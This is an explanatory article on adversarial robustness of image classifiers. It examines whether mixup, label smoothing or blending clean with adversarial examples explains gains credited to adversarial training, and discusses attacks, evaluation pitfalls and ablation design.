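# Does mixup, or blending clean and adversarial examples, explain the gains reported for adversarial training?

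## Adversarial training, mixup and the problem of telling their effects apart

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, the developer finds small changes to each input that push the model towards a wrong answer, and trains it to answer correctly anyway. Mixup, which takes much less computation, trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. Researchers have studied both mostly on image classifiers, and many published recipes use them together, along with a few other changes. When such a recipe beats an older one, its developers tend to credit the method named in the paper's title, but the gain may come from one of the other changes.

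### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a photograph by adding a pattern too faint to see.

Here "slightly" means within the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat and dog, the usual budget is 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it is usually 4/255. Some researchers limit the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one value, and results under the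 two rules are not comparable.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share it classifies correctly under every allowed change, which is how Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues define it in *RobustBench* for their public leaderboard. Nobody can compute that share exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some changes that would cause errors, so the measured figure is only an upper bound.

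Making a model robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model catalogued in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Across nearly a hundred robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 perturbation budget, clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

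### Attacks, and how they fail

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a model with weights θ on an input x with correct label y. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. FGSM works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value, then moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

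x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

A linear model shows why a single FGSM step does so much damage. If the input has n values and the model's weights have an average magnitude of m, the step shifts the output by εmn. No single value changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with n, and even a tiny CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

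Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here η is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget back into it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that it repeatedly reached nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

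Both attacks need a useful gradient. Under gradient masking, a model lacks one, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Overconfidence can cause this. If a model gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD cannot use it to search for adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. When they divided the model's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its classifications, PGD began to succeed.

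Gradient masking is common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six completely and the seventh in part. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports the same flaw in a newer defence, and adds that two existing tests would have exposed it. A paper's own results are suspicious if FGSM beats PGD, if an attack that uses no gradients beats one that does, or if random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed.

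AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to deal with such failures, is now the standard test. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The defender doesn't tune any of them. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 points. It can still overestimate robustness. For one model on the leaderboard, AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

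### Training on adversarial examples

Pure adversarial training uses adversarial examples only. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes within the budget, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the change δ that most increases the current model's loss. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the trainer approximates the maximum with PGD, running it for several steps on each batch of images and updating the model on the results before attacking the next batch. This takes a lot of compute because every PGD step needs its own pass through the network.

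Clean images enter that objective only as starting points for the attack. Many recipes put them back with a blended loss:

w · L(clean) + (1 − w) · L(adversarial)

Setting w = 0 gives pure adversarial training, and w = 1 gives ordinary training. This kind of blending averages the losses on the clean image and its adversarial version, but keeps the images themselves as separate inputs, each with its ordinary label.

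Goodfellow and colleagues already blended clean and adversarial examples, using w = 0.5, a first guess that they did not tune. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their undefended model misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples and the adversarially trained one 17.9%. They also ran an early random-noise control, which trained on random perturbations of the same size instead of adversarial ones. Depending on the kind of noise, those models still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples. In this experiment, the robustness came from the adversarial direction of the changes, since training on randomly altered images barely changed the error rate.

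### Mixup and its relatives

Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed, draws two training examples at random and averages both the inputs and the labels:

x̃ = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

ỹ = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution and lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, every value is equally likely. With a small α, most values are close to 0 or 1, so most of the averages look almost like one of the two originals.

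With λ = 0.7, mixup blends 70% of a cat image with 30% of a dog image. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog. If the model predicts 90% cat and 10% dog, its loss is −0.7 · ln 0.9 − 0.3 · ln 0.1, or about 0.76. Predicting 70% and 30% would give the lowest possible loss, about 0.61, so mixup discourages confident predictions between training images. The cat pixel changed by 30 brightness levels, far more than the 8 an attacker may use, but mixup runs no attack, so the change isn't chosen to raise the model's loss. Mixup also adds almost no computation to training. On clean images, Zhang and colleagues used it to cut the CIFAR-10 test error of a small residual network from 5.6% to 4.2%.

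Three related techniques appear in the same training recipes. CutMix (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. Cutout (DeVries and Taylor, *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, 2017) blanks out a random square of the image and keeps the label unchanged. Label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced, changes only the label, spreading a little of the target evenly across all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the true class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01.

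Mixup and CutMix also soften labels, so part of their effect may be due to label smoothing. Even a recipe that adds only mixup changes both the inputs and the labels.

### Why a reported gain is hard to attribute

Most adversarial training recipes change several things at once. Interpolated Adversarial Training applies mixup to both clean and adversarial examples and blends the two losses. AdvProp, which was reported to raise clean accuracy by using adversarial examples, also gives those examples their own normalisation layers during training (auxiliary batch normalisation). If a paper compares such a combination only with a baseline that has none of its ingredients, the result can show that the combination helps but not which ingredients produced the gain.

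Training settings that papers don't emphasize can matter just as much. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings used by 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Training ranged from 30 to 300 passes through the data, and the papers used three different strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In their own runs, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 49.45% to 56.60%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A seven-point difference is easily large enough to hide the benefit of a new method or be mistaken for one.

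The choice of stopping point caused a similar confusion around TRADES, a widely used method whose loss balances clean error against robust error. Its developers reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement over plain PGD training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, then reached 43.2% with plain PGD training by keeping a checkpoint from shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of the same run, the error was 51.4%, because robust test error rises later in training even as robust training error keeps falling, a pattern known as robust overfitting. TRADES had also stopped early. Rice and colleagues chose their checkpoint using the test data, which makes the reported error look better than it should, but by their account the TRADES result was chosen the same way.

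A reader can ask three separate questions about a reported gain: whether it is real, which ingredient caused it, and whether the model is better overall or has only gained some clean accuracy by losing some robust accuracy, or the reverse.

A reported gain may reflect only an attack that was too weak or a lucky training run. Gains from label smoothing need extra care. Pang and colleagues found that mild smoothing raised robust accuracy by half a point to a point, even under AutoAttack, but they still warned that it could mask gradients.

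Another of their experiments shows how a move along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can look like progress. They tried cutting the attack short during training, so that the model learns from weaker adversarial examples. Clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.52%. Under ten-step PGD, robust accuracy fell only from 53.58% to 52.65%, so the gain seemed to come with little loss of robustness. Under AutoAttack, it fell by about two points, from 48.51% to 46.6%. Some users would gladly accept that loss for the gain in clean accuracy, but to show that a method is better, a paper has to compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy, or improve one without lowering the other.

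### The four-cell comparison

The standard way to find out which of two ingredients caused a gain is to train with neither, with each one alone, and with both. Suppose a paper reports that adding mixup and label smoothing to pure adversarial training raises robust accuracy from 50% to 53%, and its title credits mixup. The paper has results for only two of the four conditions, neither and both. Here are four invented sets of results for the other two.

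| What is going on | Neither | Mixup only | Label smoothing only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup does all the work | 50 | 53 | 50 | 53 | 0 |
| Each adds its own share | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 50 | 53 | 53 | 53 | −3 |
| Only the pair works | 50 | 50 | 50 | 53 | +3 |

All four rows agree with the published numbers, and only the top one supports the title.

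A simple effect is the change from adding one ingredient while the other stays fixed. Mixup has two simple effects here, one without label smoothing (mixup only minus neither) and one with it (both minus label smoothing only). The interaction is the difference between them:

interaction = both − mixup only − label smoothing only + neither

If the interaction between mixup and label smoothing is zero, mixup adds the same amount with or without label smoothing, and a single number describes its effect. Otherwise, the effect of mixup depends on whether label smoothing is present, so no single number can describe it.

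In the bottom row, neither mixup nor label smoothing adds anything on its own, but together they add three points. The gain therefore belongs to the pair, and someone who read the title and adopted mixup alone would gain nothing. Papers often test their ingredients by removing them from the full recipe one at a time, but this does not solve the problem. In the bottom row, removing either ingredient lowers the result by three points, so the two losses add up to six points when the whole gain was three. Where either ingredient alone gives the full gain, removing one changes nothing, so the test makes both look useless.

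Real results can look like the bottom row. Yun and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with a hundred classes, and measured its error on clean images. The baseline error was 16.45%. Label smoothing alone raised it slightly to 16.73%, and Cutout alone raised it to 16.53%. With both, the error fell to 15.61%. If the two effects had simply added up, it would have been 16.81%, so the interaction lowered the error by 1.2 points, more than the entire 0.84-point gain over the baseline. Each figure averages the best results of three runs. *The Power of Many* (2025) makes a similar claim about robustness, that image augmentations do little one at a time and the benefit comes from combining varied ones with soft labels. Separating the two parts of that claim requires one run with the combined augmentations and ordinary labels, and another with soft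 labels alone.

The gains from different ingredients can also overlap a little. On one of the networks that Pang and colleagues tested, label smoothing alone raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.55 points and a smoother activation function alone raised it by 0.51, but the two together raised it by only 0.82. That is about a quarter of a point less than the sum of the separate gains, a difference too small to rely on without repeated runs.

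The MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, who also wanted to lower error on clean images, can be arranged as a two-by-two comparison of network size and adversarial training. Adversarial training reduced their original network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A much larger network had 1.14% error without adversarial training and an average of 0.782% with it. Adversarial training therefore reduced error by 0.10 points on the small network and about 0.36 on the large one. But they also changed the rule for when to stop training to get the 0.782% result, which may explain some of the larger reduction.

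## What mixup does to robustness without any adversarial examples

If mixup alone made models robust, it might explain some of the robustness of methods that combine it with adversarial training. Several papers have reported that mixup improves robustness, but mostly against FGSM, a single-step attack. Under multi-step attacks, models trained with mixup and no adversarial examples misclassify almost every image.

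### Early claims based on single-step attacks

In the paper that proposed mixup, Zhang and colleagues claimed that it makes networks more robust to adversarial examples. They trained large residual networks on ImageNet with and without mixup, then ran white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under attack, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under FGSM, the ordinary network classified 9.3% of images correctly and the mixup network 24.8%, so they described the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust.

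They also ran a ten-step version of FGSM. Robust accuracy fell to 0.1% for the ordinary network and 0.4% for the mixup network, and they acknowledged that neither was robust to this attack. The calculation that gave the figure of 2.7 would make the mixup network four times as robust here, although it misclassifies 996 of every 1,000 images. Top-five accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, was slightly lower for the mixup network (4.2%) than for the ordinary one (6.6%).

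Mixup looked better in a black-box test, where the attacker has no access to the target's gradients. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial examples using one ordinary network, then tested them on a second ordinary network and a mixup network. Under the ten-step attack, the second ordinary network classified 42.7% correctly and the mixup network 59.1%. Part of this difference may arise because adversarial examples carry over better between similar networks, and only the second ordinary network was trained the same way as the one used to make the examples.

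In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) extended mixup to a network's hidden layers. At each training step, they pick a layer at random and run two batches of images up to that layer. They average the two sets of internal values and the two sets of labels with the same weight, then run the rest of the network on the averaged values. When the chosen layer is the input, this is ordinary mixup.

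On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network had 36.32% robust accuracy under FGSM, the mixup network 71.51% and the Manifold Mixup network 77.50%. They listed these next to 56.10% for a network trained on PGD adversarial examples, so both kinds of mixup appear to beat adversarial training by more than 15 points with a fraction of the computation.

This comparison is much weaker than it looks. Verma and colleagues copied the figure for PGD training from Mądry and colleagues, and they do not state the budget of their own FGSM attack. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, PGD training instead did better than Manifold Mixup, with 72.80% against 65.91%. Most importantly, Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness to PGD in their tests. They had not expected full robustness, because mixing trains a model only along directions between training examples, while an attacker can move an image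 in any direction.

Yang, Khanna and colleagues tested mixup-only models under PGD in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*. Their small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 with mixup, had 96.0% clean accuracy. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy was 6.3% at a budget of 4/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, it was zero. The CIFAR-10 models still classified 46.3% of images correctly when the adversarial examples came from a different network, so a good black-box result is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who has the model itself.

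| Experiment | Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet | FGSM, 4/255 | 9.3% | 24.8% | – |
| Same networks | Ten-step FGSM, 4/255 | 0.1% | 0.4% | – |
| Verma and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, budget not stated | 36.32% | 71.51% | 77.50% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD, 4/255 | – | 6.3% | – |
| Same networks | 20-step PGD, 8/255 | – | 2.0% | – |

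A model can withstand FGSM and fail under PGD if its loss surface is curved. The direction that FGSM picks at the original image may then stop raising the loss partway, while PGD can adjust its direction after each step. Training that flattens or bends the loss surface close to each image can therefore defeat FGSM even though adversarial examples remain within the perturbation budget.

Verma and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the total change to each image. Accuracy fell to 1% for the mixup model and 0% for the Manifold Mixup model. This shows that an attacker can eventually find adversarial examples by following the gradients, so the masking isn't complete. The test doesn't measure the models' accuracy when the change is limited.

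Other researchers have applied mixup at test time. Their defence, Mixup Inference, averages a model's predictions over mixtures of the input image with other images. A later evaluation with attacks designed for this defence found it much less robust than its developers had reported.

### From the mixup loss to an adversarial loss

There is also a theoretical argument that mixup should improve robustness. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed that, under certain assumptions, the mixup loss is approximately an upper bound on an adversarial loss. Training that lowers the mixup loss would then lower the adversarial loss too.

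Their robustness result concerns two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Write f(x) for the model's raw output, which is positive when it predicts class 1, and p for the probability it gives that class. The loss is

ln(1 + exp f(x)) − y · f(x)

The label y enters this loss only through a simple product. On average, then, training on a label that is 70% class 1 and 30% class 0 is the same as using label 1 with probability 0.7 and label 0 otherwise. This lets them rewrite every mixup example as a training image xᵢ that keeps its own label but moves part of the way towards another training image r, chosen at random:

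xᵢ + s · (r − xᵢ)

The fraction s corresponds to 1 − λ but has a different distribution, because an image is more likely to supply the label when it makes up more of the mixture. The average of s is one third with α = 1 and one seventh with α = 0.2, which Zhang and colleagues used for some of their ImageNet networks.

The next step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near xᵢ using its first and second derivatives. It gives

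mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + A + B + C

A = E[s] · average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) · (r̄ − xᵢ)

B = ½ E[s²] · average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · (∇f(xᵢ) · (r − xᵢ))²

Here r̄ is the average training image and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. C depends on the curvature of f. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so networks built from them are piecewise linear and C is zero.

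B penalises a large gradient in the directions of other training images. To see what A does, shift the data so that the average image is zero, and suppose the model classifies every training image correctly. For a ReLU network without constant terms, f(xᵢ) equals ∇f(xᵢ) · xᵢ, so A becomes

A = E[s] · average of |yᵢ − pᵢ| · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ · ‖xᵢ‖ · |cos θᵢ|

where θᵢ is the angle between the gradient and the image. This is a penalty on the size of the gradient, and it is heaviest where the prediction is furthest from the label.

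An attacker who may change the image by a total (L2) distance of η raises the loss, to second order, to

ordinary loss + η · |yᵢ − pᵢ| · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ + ½ η² · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The attacker's middle term matches A if η is set to

ηᵢ = E[s] · ‖xᵢ‖ · |cos θᵢ|

and B is at least as large as the attacker's last term at that distance. The approximate mixup loss is therefore at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss, with a separate attack radius ηᵢ for each training image. For a single radius that covers all images, Zhang, Deng and colleagues take the smallest cosine and a lower limit on the length of the inputs.

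The radius depends on the data and the trained model. In a linear model, ‖xᵢ‖ · |cos θᵢ| is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. With α = 1, the bound therefore covers attacks that move an image, on average, a third of the way to the boundary. The radius shrinks if the boundary is close to an image, and the theorem does not guarantee any minimum distance between them.

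A fixed budget of 8/255 requires far more. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. For the theorem to cover every such change to a linear model with α = 1, each training image would have to be at an L2 distance of at least 5.2 from the boundary. Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured the cosines on 100 random points with ten values each, not on photographs. The smallest cosine in a small network rose from about 0.00002 to 0.061 during training, although several points had cosines above 0.8. With α = 1, a cosine of 0.061 gives a radius of only about 2% of an input's length.

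The result also rests on several assumptions:

- The second-order approximations hold. Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked the one for the mixup loss on a simple two-dimensional dataset, where it was close. But mixup can move an image most of the way to another image, and a Taylor expansion is most reliable for small moves.
- There are two classes, and the model already classifies all the training examples correctly.
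- The model is linear, or a ReLU network of the kind described above, and no training input is too close to zero.
- The bound concerns the average loss on training images. It is not a guarantee about the share of test images that survive an attack.

The argument suits FGSM because the penalties act on the gradient at the training image, which is the only gradient FGSM uses. A ReLU network is linear only within each piece, and the gradient changes when an image crosses into another piece. PGD exploits those changes, which the expansion leaves out. Zhang, Deng and colleagues draw a similar limit. They say that mixup can help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leave combining mixup with adversarial training against stronger attacks to future work. Their demonstration of robustness, on SVHN, used FGSM.

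Yang and colleagues offered a different theoretical account, based on the thickness of the decision boundary. They measured thickness along a straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it, as how much of the line lies between even odds and fairly high confidence. An ideal mixup model's probabilities change at a steady rate along a line between two training images, and they proved a related result, that mixup makes the thinnest band of probabilities as thick as possible. In their experiments, mixup produced thicker boundaries than ordinary training, and the networks were more robust to common image corruptions such as blur and noise. However, the thicker boundaries did not make them robust to PGD, as the 2.0% result shows.

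They then tried to thicken the boundary further by sometimes replacing one of the two images with pure noise, which they assigned to an extra class. This raised robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 2.0% to 11.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.0% to 94.4%. The spread across runs was 3.3 points, and they used only ordinary PGD for the white-box test, so robust accuracy might be lower under a stronger attack. Even 11.7% is far below what adversarial training achieves.

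### Mixup with and without ordinary augmentation

Most image classifiers train on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of their images. Papers on mixup usually combine it with these classical augmentations, which makes it hard to tell what mixup does by itself. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) tested mixup and classical augmentations separately.

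They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five newer augmentations: mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and, on CIFAR-10 only, extra images from a diffusion model. They applied each one to between 10% and 100% of training examples, in ten-point steps, and averaged three runs per setting. They tested each augmentation alone and combined with classical augmentation, which here meant random crops, horizontal flips, rotations and colour changes. None of the networks trained on adversarial examples. The attack was PGD with 100 steps, which is much stronger than FGSM at the same budget.

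Their summary compares each combination with a network trained without any augmentation:

| Newer augmentation | Robust accuracy, alone | Robust accuracy, with classical | Clean accuracy, alone | Clean accuracy, with classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Much higher | Baseline | Much higher |
| Mixup | Much lower | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Much higher |
| Manifold Mixup | Much lower | Slightly higher | Much higher | Much higher |
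| CutMix | Much lower | Slightly higher | Much higher | Much higher |
| Cutout | Slightly lower | Much higher | Slightly higher | Much higher |
| Diffusion images | About the same | Slightly higher | Much lower | Slightly higher |

Mixup alone made the networks less robust, and robustness fell further as the share of mixed examples rose. Robustness rose clearly above the baseline only when classical augmentation was present, and Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only in combination with it.

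The table supports a stronger conclusion about mixup, which lowered robustness on this coarse scale both with and without classical augmentation. Mixup alone made robustness much lower than the baseline, and adding it to classical augmentation reduced robustness from much higher than the baseline to only slightly higher. The gain in the combined networks therefore seems to come from the crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, with mixup removing some of it.

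Classical augmentation probably doesn't explain the original FGSM result. Zhang and colleagues used random crops and flips on ImageNet for both ordinary training and mixup, so their comparison corresponds to "classical" against "both". Mixup did better in that comparison, under FGSM, but worse in the experiments of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, under 100-step PGD. The datasets and networks also differ, but the change of attack is a likely reason for the reversal, because little of the ImageNet gain remained under a ten-step attack.

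Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues looked for a cause in the shape of the decision boundary. They sampled random points at a fixed distance from each test image and counted how often the model's prediction changed. Predictions changed more often in the less robust networks, and mixup alone was among the worst methods. This result fits poorly with the common explanation that mixup smooths the boundary, which Verma and colleagues illustrated with a two-dimensional toy problem.

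Their other explanation is less convincing. They compared augmented images with two published sets of altered images. The robust set contains patterns that robust models rely on, and the non-robust set contains patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. The nearest neighbour was in the non-robust set for 52.82% of mixup images, against 13.36% for classical augmentation. But mixup images were also more often closest to the robust set, at 19.71% against 8.81%. The ratio of non-robust to robust neighbours was even higher for Cutout images than for mixup images, yet Cutout hardly reduced robustness.

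The main results use very small budgets, 1/255 per value or an L2 distance of 0.1, which Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose to be just large enough to reveal differences between networks. The L2 attack still fooled most CIFAR-10 networks on more than half of the test images, so the decision boundary was within 0.1 of those images, far closer than the 5.2 calculated above. When they raised the budget to the usual 8/255, every CIFAR-10 network in their plots got at least 99.75% of images wrong. The experiment therefore shows how augmentation affects robustness to very small perturbations in networks that have almost no robustness at the usual budget, but not what mixup does to an adversarially trained network.

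### Augmentation papers in 2026

Some recent work still tests adversarial robustness only with FGSM. *S^2-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that pastes transformed patches of an image back into the same image and blends fractal patterns into them. Its robustness table covers ordinary image corruptions and one adversarial attack, FGSM. On CIFAR-100, the method had an FGSM error of 72.52%, against 75.66% for AdAutoMix, the best of the five earlier mixing methods in the table. The table has no row for ordinary training or plain mixup, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy comes from mixing.

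Islam and colleagues also support their method with a second-order expansion, like the 2020 argument for mixup. They predict a larger benefit under attack than on clean images, and they cite the FGSM result as consistent with this. FGSM is a poor test of whether the prediction holds for robustness in general, because a local expansion can be accurate near an image and still miss what PGD finds further away.

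Their recipe's gains also can't be credited to the new method alone, because the full version randomly alternates between it and ordinary mixup, CutMix and a third mixing technique. The full version reaches 82.74% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a small residual network, while the new method without the others reaches 81.73%, below the 82.32% they list for AdAutoMix. The FGSM result appears next to the 82.74% figure, so it seems to be for the full version.

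Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AGVBench*, compared 30 augmentation methods for identifying people by the veins in their palms or fingers, using five datasets, seven architectures, and both FGSM and PGD attacks. On one palm dataset, mixup raised the clean accuracy of a small residual network from 71.45% to 95.27%. But they report that the mixing methods with the best clean accuracy were often vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so choosing an augmentation for a security system by clean accuracy alone could be a serious mistake.

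The vein results also suggest that the augmentations which helped Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues on photographs of animals and vehicles may not help on other kinds of image. Two classical augmentations lowered accuracy on the same palm dataset, flipping from 71.45% to 67.55% and rotation to 63.27%. Mixup lowered accuracy on one of the finger datasets from 84.51% to 79.87%.

### What a mixup-only control can show

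A mixup-only control is a model trained with the mixup from a combined recipe but without its adversarial examples. Papers on Interpolated Adversarial Training include such controls in their tables. Testing the control under a strong attack shows whether mixup alone could produce the reported robustness. If a combined recipe has 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 and its mixup-only control has 2%, the recipe needs its adversarial examples. Testing the same control only with FGSM could suggest that the recipe doesn't need them.

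Comparing the control with ordinary training also shows how much mixup adds to clean accuracy without adversarial examples. This helps to judge whether mixup might explain a combined recipe's better clean accuracy.

Comparing standard training with and without mixup can't show how mixup affects a model that also trains on adversarial examples, because the two may interact. Measuring that effect requires comparing adversarial training with and without mixup.

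The test at 8/255 also would not detect real damage from mixup to an ordinary model's small remaining robustness, because the control already scores near zero. Smaller budgets reveal such damage, as they did for Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, but an effect at 1/255 may not carry over to 8/255.

The other training settings, including classical augmentation and weight decay, have to match as well. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, mixup lowered clean error by 1.29 points, from 5.53% to 4.24%, with a weight decay of 0.0001. With 0.0005, it lowered the error by only 0.50 points, from 5.18% to 4.68%. If each method uses the weight decay that gives it the lower error, the gain is 0.94 points.

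Finally, a mixup-only control doesn't separate the effect of mixing images from that of mixing labels. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects for clean error, again with a weight decay of 0.0001. Mixing the images but keeping the label of the larger component gave an error of 5.17%, and label smoothing on unmixed images gave 5.25% at best. Mixed images with smoothed labels gave 4.98%, compared with 4.24% for standard mixup, which mixes the labels in the same proportions as the images. Most of the clean gain therefore depended on matching those proportions. These runs measured only clean error, so they don't show which part of mixup affects robustness.

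## Training on clean and adversarial examples together

Many adversarial training recipes keep some clean images in the training data. This usually protects clean accuracy, but the proportion of clean images can greatly affect robustness. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) nearly doubled robust accuracy on ImageNet just by removing the clean images.

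### Gradients and batch statistics

The gradient of the blended loss is a weighted average of the clean gradient g_c, with weight w, and the adversarial gradient g_a, with weight 1 − w. A small training step of size η along it changes the adversarial loss by about

−η · [ (1 − w) · ‖g_a‖² + w · (g_a · g_c) ]

Training on clean images helps to lower the adversarial loss if the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses point in similar directions, and hinders it if their dot product is negative. Suppose the gradients have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3. If the clean loss has weight w = 0.5, the adversarial loss falls at 0.5 − 0.15 = 35% of the rate under pure adversarial training. With w = 0.8, it rises, because 0.2 − 0.24 is negative. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that this conflict grows with the perturbation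 budget, and that a weighted average therefore doesn't give the best trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

Developers can set the proportion through the loss weights or through the number of images of each kind. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used both. Their batches had m images, k of them adversarial, and each adversarial image had a weight of λ in the loss. The adversarial share of the total weight was

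λk / ((m − k) + λk)

With their usual values of m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, half the images were adversarial but they had only 23% of the weight.

Setting the proportion of adversarial images by their number in the batch differs from setting it by their weight in the loss when a network uses batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each internal feature's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. At test time, it uses running averages of the means and variances from training. The number of adversarial images affects these statistics, but their weight in the loss does not.

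Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and variance 2 on adversarial ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1.75. After normalisation, the feature averages −0.38 on clean images and +0.38 on adversarial ones, and the same scale and offset must work for both.

### An early sweep with a one-step attack

Kurakin and colleagues varied k, the number of adversarial images in each batch, from 0 to 32 on ImageNet. They replaced clean images with their adversarial versions, keeping the batch size fixed. Their attack took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

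| Adversarial images out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per batch gave most of the gain without lowering clean accuracy. Going from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and hardly changed accuracy under attack, so most of the experiments used 16.

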